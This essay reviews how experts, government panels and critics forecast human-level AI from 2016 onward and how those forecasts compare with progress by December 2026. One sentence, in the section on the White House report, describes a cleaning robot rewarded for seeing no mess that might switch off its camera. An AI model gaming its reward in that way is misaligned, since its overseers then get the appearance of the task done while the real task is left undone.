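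The unmet milestones mostly involve games and robots. Some of the game milestones are unmet for lack of interest. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it took its information from the game's software rather than from a video of the screen, and DeepMind then turned to other projects. A laboratory that tried might well get a system to play from video within a year, in which case the milestone is already "feasible". Lack of interest doesn't explain the laundry milestone, because companies have put a great deal of money into household robots, which in 2026 still failed at most real household tasks.

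### Why the milestones say little about HLMI

On a list of 32 milestones, a forecaster who predicts the mathematics milestones too late and the robotics milestones too early can still get the total about right. These errors do not cancel in a forecast of HLMI. The 2016 definition requires machines to do every task, so HLMI arrives only when they can do the last one. Proving theorems thirty years earlier than forecast would not make HLMI arrive sooner if machines still could not fold laundry.

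The researchers also seem to have been wrong about which tasks would come last. They expected AI to produce publishable mathematics in 43 years and HLMI to arrive in 45, which suggests they thought a machine that could do research mathematics could do nearly everything else. AI can now largely do such mathematics, but HLMI has not arrived. This could mean that HLMI is much closer than 2061 or that mathematics was a poor guide to it, and the survey can't be used to tell which.

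The forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, as one would expect from a 10% chance. The rest of the HLMI forecast cannot be checked yet.

### How far later surveys have moved

The forecast date for human-level AI stayed near 2060 in the 2022 survey. In October 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Their forecast for full automation of labour also moved nearly fifty years earlier, to 2116, but that was still about seventy years after their date for human-level AI.

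Even after that shift, researchers underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which over a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

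In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, said 2047.

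The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, or more exactly that most of the panel will agree by then that it has. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, or around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it puts the 2026 experts' forecast within a few years of the machine learning researchers' forecast from 2016, rather than the roughly ten years apart that the 2050 figure suggests. The 2026 forecast uses a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work.

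The panel's shorter-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. The median expert forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

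## The White House, Stanford and parliamentary reports of 2016

Grace's team had its answers by June 2016 but didn't publish them until the following year. In the meantime, three other groups published reports that discussed general AI: a Stanford panel in September 2016, and the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons on 12 October. None of them expected general AI soon, and only the White House estimated how many years away it was. Their reports were mostly about other subjects, such as jobs, biased algorithms and driverless cars.

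### The White House's consensus

The White House published its forecast in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council defined general AI as a future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", and saw a "broad chasm" between this and the AI of the day. It reported a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community", shared by its own technology committee, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In their cover letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would reach broad intelligence at or above the human level in the next 20 years (before October 2036).

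The subcommittee that prepared the text included White House staff and officials from twenty federal departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and NASA. Ed Felten, a computer scientist on leave from Princeton, helped lead it. The White House had also held five public workshops with outside experts that summer, which more than 2,000 people attended, and had received 161 written responses to a request for comments.

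The footnote to the "consensus" sentence cites no poll. It gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", which is hard to call a consensus, and the earliest date was only 14 years away. The rest of the footnote describes past mistakes, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. Such mistakes are a good reason to distrust optimists, but they aren't evidence of what experts thought in 2016.

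Sixteen pages later, the council did cite the Müller and Bostrom poll, as an example of how a government might track expert opinion. It reported that half the respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and called such predictions highly uncertain. A date 24 years away just about fits "at least decades", but the poll does not fit the cover letter's "very unlikely", since a straight line from the poll's 10% point in 2022 to its 50% point in 2040 gives about a 41% chance by 2036.

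The poll's easier definition and its many respondents from the field of general AI explain part of the gap. But Grace's survey that summer had neither feature, and its combined forecast still gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years.

### What the public submissions said

The consensus probably came from conversations and written responses. The council recorded that leading researchers at its events saw "no clear path toward General AI", and some of the written responses used similar language. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints excerpts from 14 of the 161 responses, chosen because they dealt with safety or the long term.

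Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, came closest to the council's wording. He said most experts thought AI worked well only in specialised domains, and that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". Stephen Smith wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. Neither excerpt mentions a poll. Both men were writing about machines far beyond human ability, so a researcher who shared their doubts could still have expected a machine to match people by 2040.

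Other respondents disagreed more about how dangerous AI would be than about when human-level AI would arrive. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, because AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on AI that understands its users' values, but said this would matter "over the very long term". Nate Soares of MIRI wrote of "high levels of uncertainty about the future of AI among experts", which is a better description of the surveys of the time than "consensus".

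### Seventeen experts on life in 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project meant to assess AI every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired its panel of 17. Most members were AI professors, but the panel also included an economist, a law professor and researchers from industry. Two members, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, were well-known sceptics about human-level AI.

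The project's standing committee had asked the panel how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, not when general AI would arrive. The panel relied mainly on its members' own expertise. It found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built machines with their own long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future. It also saw no general-purpose AI, because each application still took years of specialised research.

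Elsewhere the panel went much further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Max Tegmark, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, called this claim controversial in a news article that the site gotcha! reposted. In the same article, Stuart Russell agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat, but wondered whether it was too rosy. The panel gave no argument in its overview for the claim that such robots are probably impossible, and a statement about the next 14 years is very little evidence for it.

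The panel may have wanted to reassure the public. It warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) described the aim as starting conversations about how society might shape the technology.

### The Commons committee

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) was the most cautious of the three reports about timing. It gave no date for general AI and noted "continuing debate" about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. It also quoted a warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever".

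The committee had ten members from three parties when it published its report. It had received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses, and three members had visited DeepMind, where they met Hassabis and Suleyman. Their note of the visit covers AlphaGo, health care, ethics and safety, but not when the founders expected general AI.

Two witnesses discussed timing in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said general AI was "an extremely long way away". Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reported that the average expert in several surveys gave it even odds of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He thought these experts might be optimistic, having chosen to work in the field,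 but knew the technology better than outsiders did. The committee's report discussed general AI without mentioning the figures or Jennings's remark. Its phrase "continuing debate" summarized the two witnesses' views fairly but was less informative than their evidence.

### Obama's interview

In a Wired interview published at the same time as the White House report, Obama said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) quotes him as saying that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the singularity.

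Obama wanted benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it came in "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, a later generation could see it coming and deal with it. He added "if ever", because some people thought the problem was harder than it looked. Three to five decades from 2016 is 2046 to 2066, which is close to the medians in several surveys of the period. He did not mention the chance that general AI would come much sooner.

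### Why the panels turned to nearer problems

The National Science and Technology Council's argument for its priorities did not depend entirely on its forecast. It wrote that long-term worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not those worries were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and to fund some research on the longer term.

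One of these problems was unintended bias. The council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a program to spot false names. The program learns that a first name found nowhere else in the data is more likely to be made up. This works for most people, but members of a small ethnic group with its own first names are more likely to have a name that appears only once, so the program wrongly flags their names more often. This happens even if the data represent the population perfectly and the programmers have no prejudice. Some judges were already using risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions, where a similar error could help to keep somebody in prison.

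The council's safety examples came from a recent paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its camera. The example supports the council's argument well, because the same fault would be far more dangerous in a more capable machine, and researchers could study it in simple ones.

The third concern was jobs. The council expected automation to hit lower-paid workers hardest, and the White House followed up in December with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The MPs heard conflicting predictions about employment and asked for better training. They thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted a standing commission on AI to begin work on bias, transparency and safety.

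### Hibbard, MIRI and the JASON advisers

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the White House had badly understated the impact of AI. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing, citing only the venture capitalist Frank Chen. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) said the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

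He argued that our minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce better ones. These minds could differ in size as much as buildings do, and the rich would be able to afford the largest and use them to get richer. His nearer-term worry was that people would make talking machines their constant companions, and that the machines could then manipulate them. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, whereas the council had asked for transparency mainly where public bodies used AI to make decisions about people.

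Hibbard gave no dates, so he could have accepted "at least decades" and still thought the council's comparison absurd. His point about talking machines has held up well, because chatbot companions became popular within about seven years.

MIRI was much happier with the council, although few organisations worried more about general AI. It called the result "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. It also called the policy advice on general AI reasonable, but did not comment on the supposed consensus. Soares's submission had recommended technical research and opposed broad regulation, which is some evidence for the council's claim that worried and unworried people wanted similar policies in 2016.

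In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Defense Department a more dismissive assessment. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* described general AI as a small research area that attracted attention out of proportion to its success. JASON thought most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats uninformed at best. It advised the department to keep its own work on general AI modest and to concentrate on AI that helps people do their jobs.

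### The forecasts and the advice in December 2026

Only half of the 20 years in the White House forecast have passed. The forecast has not failed, because no system clearly meets the council's definition yet. The best models still do some ordinary office work worse than employees do. But "very unlikely" now looks too confident. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and even that may be low, since their shorter-term forecasts soon proved too cautious.

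The council's reasoning has aged worse than its date. It thought that nobody could turn a narrow system into a general one, because each application seemed to need its own methods. Language models began with the narrow task of predicting the next piece of text, and the same models now translate, write programs and prove theorems. The council had also asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer:

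| Sign | The council's example | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Partly: models do many open-ended tasks on a computer, but robots still fail at most housework |
| One method replacing several | A single method for problems that used to need different ones | Yes |
| Skills that carry over to new tasks | A model trained on English–Spanish translation quickly learns Chinese–French, or to write poetry in Russian | Yes |

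The Stanford panel appears to have been right that AI was not an imminent threat in 2016, since ten years have passed without a catastrophe. It was wrong to expect that each application would continue to need years of its own research. It was also too optimistic in expecting self-driving cars to end traffic jams and parking problems by 2030. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but both problems remain common there.

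The policy advice is easier to assess than the forecast, because it was meant for years that have now passed. Work on bias and safety was worth doing whether general AI was ten years away or a hundred. But the argument for leaving superintelligence out of current policy holds only while near and distant general AI call for the same measures, so somebody has to notice when the measures start to differ. The council recognized this and recommended that its subcommittee report regularly on milestones and that companies tell the government when one was near. Obama left office three months later. The United States and Britain announced government institutes to test the most advanced models only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. By then the two cases had begun to require different policies, since testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't help a defendant with a biased risk score.

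## Why Ng, Etzioni, Brooks and Marcus thought human-level AI remote

Two members of the Stanford panel, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, also argued individually that human-level AI was remote. Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Three other critics were about as well known. Andrew Ng had helped start Google's deep learning team and had become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. François Chollet, an engineer at Google, had written Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. Gary Marcus was a psychologist at New York University.

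Some of their claims were about when human-level AI would arrive, and others were about what deep learning could not do. A critic can be right about one and wrong about the other. Even if deep learning cannot reason, human-level AI may be close, because somebody may soon find a method that can.

| Critic | Claim about dates | Claim about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015 | Hostile AI may be hundreds or thousands of years away | Human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms |
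| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence is more than 25 years away | Success at narrow tasks does not carry over to broad ones |
| Brooks, 2017–18 | AGI is much further away than most pundits say | Doing one task well is poor evidence of general competence |
| Chollet, 2017 | None | AI cannot improve itself explosively |
| Marcus, 2018 | None | Deep learning alone lacks reasoning, abstraction and common sense |

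### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a reporter asked Ng about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng replied, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might be dying of pollution there in a few centuries, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he didn't know.

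The argument is better than the joke suggests, because it does not depend only on advanced AI being far away. Ng said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. If nobody can tell what an advanced AI will look like, safety research may solve the wrong problem, even if that AI is only forty years away. In March 2016 he said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

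He also had a technical reason. He said in Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that deep learning was very good at one thing, learning to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a caption, but that learning concepts would be hard. He told Splinter that translation programs had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need new algorithms.

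Ng was right about the data, since language models still train on vastly more text than any person reads. But they now translate very well despite learning inefficiently. It is debatable whether they needed "significantly different algorithms". The Transformer was a new design, but it learns by backpropagation like its predecessors, and it still turns an input (the text so far) into an output (the next piece of text).

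Stuart Russell answered the Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought AI development was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Overpopulation would build up slowly after people had settled there, so they could deal with it then. A very capable AI might be dangerous as soon as somebody built it, and many companies were trying to build one.

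Ng has kept his opinion of the danger but seems to have shortened his timeline. In March 2017 he still said that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). In Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), he said that AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, was decades away. Because sentience and AGI are different, he hasn't quite retracted his earlier forecast.

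In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng also proposed a test in which a judge designs several days of work on an ordinary computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. The developers don't know the job in advance, so they can't tune the machine to it.

In September 2026 Ng called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In 2023 he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at roughly one in 10 million. By comparison, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, or a chance of one in a million per century. Astronomers get that figure from craters and from counting asteroids. Ng has nothing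 similar to count, so it is hard to see how he could be that sure.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni thought that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of the wrong people, so he ran his own. In March 2016 the AAAI, the scientific society for AI researchers, sent a one-question anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows, or 41%, answered.

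| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Some of the fellows agreed with him on timing in their comments. Inverse reports that one wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

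The answer options hide a lot of disagreement, though. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 3000. Fellows also couldn't give probabilities, so one who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who saw no chance of it in that time.

Russell had ticked it himself. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni's reasoning implied that Russell saw no threat, although he was among the best-known people warning of one. It implied the same about Bostrom, who thought that existing surveys put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked about it, and more than half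 of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

They also rejected the 25-year horizon, writing that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The poll can't settle this, the main point in dispute, because people who agree on the date can disagree about when to start preparing.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 but did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years". He apologised for having quoted a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, said his article had offered unique data, and left the remaining disagreements for time to settle. The data do support the narrower claim that very few senior researchers expected superintelligence before 2041. Etzioni was also closer to his critics than his article suggested. In Carmichael (2016), *The Beginner's Guide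 to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

Etzioni expected a long wait because he thought superhuman skill at a narrow task such as Go does not lead to human-level performance on a broad range of tasks. As evidence, he cited a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds in New York. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass it, and no team scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

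That evidence held for about three years, until September 2019, when the institute's own program, Aristo, got over 90% on the exam's multiple-choice questions, excluding those with diagrams. Aristo relied heavily on BERT and similar language models. Etzioni was right that engineers could not turn a Go program into a general one, but they didn't need to, because models trained on text were broad from the start.

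None of the fellows had expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. The other answers can't be checked until at least 2041. In February 2020 Etzioni wrote that warning signs of human-level AI getting close would include machines formulating learning problems for themselves, driving cars without help and working as doctors. By December 2026, AI agents were designing machine learning experiments and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, although both still needed some human help.

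### Brooks on performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (September 2017), Brooks described seven mistakes to try to explain why other people's forecasts were so early. The most important for human-level AI is mistaking performance for competence, which he had already named in the title of a 2015 essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*.

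If someone tells you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you can safely assume that they know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and that it isn't food. A captioning program of 2017 could produce the same sentence without any of this knowledge. We can infer a person's broader competence from their performance on one task because certain human abilities tend to occur together. The same inference fails for machines, so impressive demonstrations make them seem more capable than they are.

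Another of the seven mistakes Brooks described is imagining magic. An iPhone would have amazed Isaac Newton, but he could not have guessed that it needed recharging. Brooks argued that people likewise don't know the limits of an AGI that nobody can build, so they credit it with unlimited power, and no evidence can prove them wrong. This is a fair complaint about some descriptions of superintelligence, but the same ignorance should have made Brooks less confident that AGI was "far, far further away" than other pundits said. He partly admitted this by quoting Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

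The warning about competence has partly held up. A language model can answer the questions about the frisbee and thousands of others, so its performance on one task is a much better guide to its other abilities than a captioning program's was. But language models still don't have the same combinations of abilities as people, since the best models are far better at mathematics than at ordinary office work.

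One of Brooks's supporting claims is now out of date. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, so machines were a long way from improving themselves by rewriting their own code. By 2026 language models were completing software tasks that take skilled people many hours. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) acknowledges "real progress" by coding assistants but calls programming a narrow field. That is an odd reason to dismiss the progress, because in 2017 Brooks treated understanding code as a test of whether AI could improve itself.

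### Brooks's dated predictions

In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) put dates on dozens of events in self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave some events a latest date and many others an earliest date, marked "NET" for "no earlier than". For events he did not expect to live to see, he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

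In the summer of 2026 he scored all the remaining entries dated before 2030, some of them early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. These are the main ones about AI and robots:

| Event | Brooks's date | Brooks's view in 2026 | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 | Doubtful, since language models are deep learning |
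| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into obvious patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Partly met |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026 | No demonstration yet | Right so far |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very likely right |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | In use NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very likely right |
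| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | Open | Open |
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | Open, with no agreed test |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | NET 2048 | Open | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open | Open, with no agreed test |

Brooks is too generous to himself on the first entry. He had predicted something beyond deep learning, but his January 2026 review explains that language models are built on deep neural networks. He deserves credit for the timing, and for saying that researchers would already have published the key papers, as Google researchers had done with the Transformer paper in 2017. But he admits he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. He also expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era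 of deep learning was over.

He is perhaps too hard on himself on the second entry. He objects that a language model retains nothing beyond the text it is given. Chatbots now store notes on earlier conversations and read them back, which is clumsy but does carry context over. They do, however, have recognisable habits of speech.

Many of Brooks's successes are "no earlier than" predictions, which are easy to get right. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks knows this, and expects to be able to mark his Mars predictions as "having been not wrong". Still, his caution had some value when others were promising much more. He kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true.

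Brooks's hardest prediction to score is that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. The cars still relied on such help in December 2025, when they blocked junctions during a power cut while waiting for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But a passenger in 2018 would have called the cars driverless, so the prediction looks more like a miss than Brooks allows.

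Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall. That is true of his predictions about robots, but his AI table has almost nothing on writing, programming or mathematics, where progress has been fastest. He did worse when he judged machine learning in general. He called its achievements "rather pathetic compared to human performance" in Brooks (2020), *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, five months before GPT-3. He pointed out that a Go program would have to start from zero on a board of a different size, which was a fair criticism of the systems he had in mind.

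### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

Chollet made a narrower argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (November 2017). He disputed I. J. Good's old argument that machines smarter than people would keep designing smarter ones, and he gave no date for human-level AI.

Chollet argued that every intelligence is specialised. A human brain suits a human body in a human society, so there is no single quantity called intelligence that a machine could keep increasing. Circumstances also limit what a clever mind can do, and most people with extremely high IQs never make a great discovery. Most of our abilities lie outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. No single person has ever designed something smarter than a person, and if AI is built, civilisation will build it. Chollet therefore expected AI to join a process of improvement that was already under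 way, without suddenly speeding it up.

He thought science was already such a process. Scientists build better instruments and use them to do better science, and the number of scientists and their funding have grown exponentially. Yet he thought progress had been roughly steady, because discoveries get harder as a field matures.

A simple model of a system's ability, *I*, illustrates the disagreement. If the system improves in proportion to its ability, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and growth is exponential. If each further improvement also gets harder in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel, so d*I*/d*t* = *c* and growth is linear. Chollet expected something like this linear growth. If difficulty rises more slowly than ability, growth still speeds up.

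Yudkowsky replied that December. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a moderate difference between minds can matter a great deal. He also objected to using science as the example, because scientists' brains have stayed about the same while their problems got harder. An AI that improved its own ability to do research would not be limited by an unchanging brain.

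No intelligence explosion has happened, but AI has only recently become useful in AI research, so this is weak evidence for Chollet's view. In 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI in about five years, where he had previously said ten. He had long complained that language models mostly recalled patterns from their training, and in 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. At the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 75% of them. Chollet's shorter forecast is consistent with his 2017 essay, which was about what happens after human-level AI and left open how soon it might come.

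### Marcus on what deep learning lacked

Marcus made the most detailed case against deep learning. His January 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, lists ten problems, including that the method needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, copes badly with open-ended reasoning and makes poor use of what people already know about the world.

Marcus gave the example of a made-up word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Once you hear the definition, you can say at once whether you have any. You have learnt an abstract rule from one sentence, while a neural network of the time needed thousands or millions of examples. Common sense was another weakness, and Marcus doubted that training a network to sort things into categories would ever teach it whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

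Marcus had been showing since the 1990s why neural networks struggle with abstract rules. Suppose you train a simple network to copy binary numbers but show it only even ones, which all end in 0. If you then give it 0111, it typically answers 0110, whereas a person would see that the rule is to copy the number and answer 0111. The correct last digit was always 0 in training, so the network learnt to output 0 there whatever the input, and it fails on numbers outside the range of its examples.

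Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. The rule "output = *x*", for example, works for every *x*, including numbers the program has never seen.

Language models can now handle his examples. Since about 2020 they have been able to use a new word after a one-sentence definition, and they have no trouble with the polyester salad. They also reason well enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. But they still need enormous amounts of training data, nobody fully understands how they reach their answers, and they still make things up. The need for data is mostly a matter of cost, but unreliable answers are a large part of why the models can't yet replace employees.

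It is less clear whether deep learning did all this alone. Marcus argued in 2025 that the best systems had vindicated him, because they write and run computer code, which is symbol manipulation. He was partly right. A proof checker is a purely symbolic program, and few people would have trusted 17 million lines of proof without one. But a neural network wrote those lines, and it had learnt to handle symbols from examples, which Marcus had thought neural networks would do poorly.

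The 2018 paper gave no date for AGI, but Marcus has since made predictions that are easier to check. He forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he has been right about AGI so far. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct.

In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if there was no AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, which Musk did not take up. Marcus listed five things he did not expect AI to do by then, and would lose if it did three. The five were following the plot of a film, answering hard questions about a novel, cooking competently in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check. With three years left, AI can do the last of these and seems close to doing the film, novel and code tasks, but no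 robot is close to cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

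## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun expected before 2020 and how they revised it

The researchers who did most to build deep learning did not expect it to reach human level soon either. Geoffrey Hinton of Google and the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of Facebook shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2018, Hinton and LeCun thought human-level AI might take a century, and Bengio refused to give a date. All three have since given estimates that include the early 2030s.

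Two sources record most of what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun thought before 2020. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including all three men, for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). The table also includes Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two pioneers who expected human-level AI sooner.

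| Date | Who | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Schmidhuber | The great turning points of history seem to converge on about 2040 | His own paper |
| 2015 | Hinton | "No sooner than 2070" | The New Yorker |
| 2015 | Sutton | 25% chance by 2030, 10% chance of never | The New Yorker |
| 2018 | Hinton | Somewhere between 10 and 100 years | Ford |
| 2018 | Bengio | No date, but not in the next few years | Ford |
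| 2018 | LeCun | Perhaps 50 years, perhaps 100 | Ford |
| March 2023 | Hinton | "20 years or less" | CBS interview |
| May 2023 | Hinton | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | Twitter |
| August 2023 | Bengio | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | His blog |
| October 2024 | LeCun | Several years or a decade, possibly much longer | X, formerly Twitter |
| April 2025 | Hinton | 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less | CBS interview |
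| November 2026 | Hinton | Superintelligence is closer than he ever believed | Lecture in Toronto |

These statements do not all concern the same event. Hinton's 2018 answer was about a machine that could pass for a person in a two-hour conversation. His May 2023 range was for digital intelligence overtaking people, which is harder.

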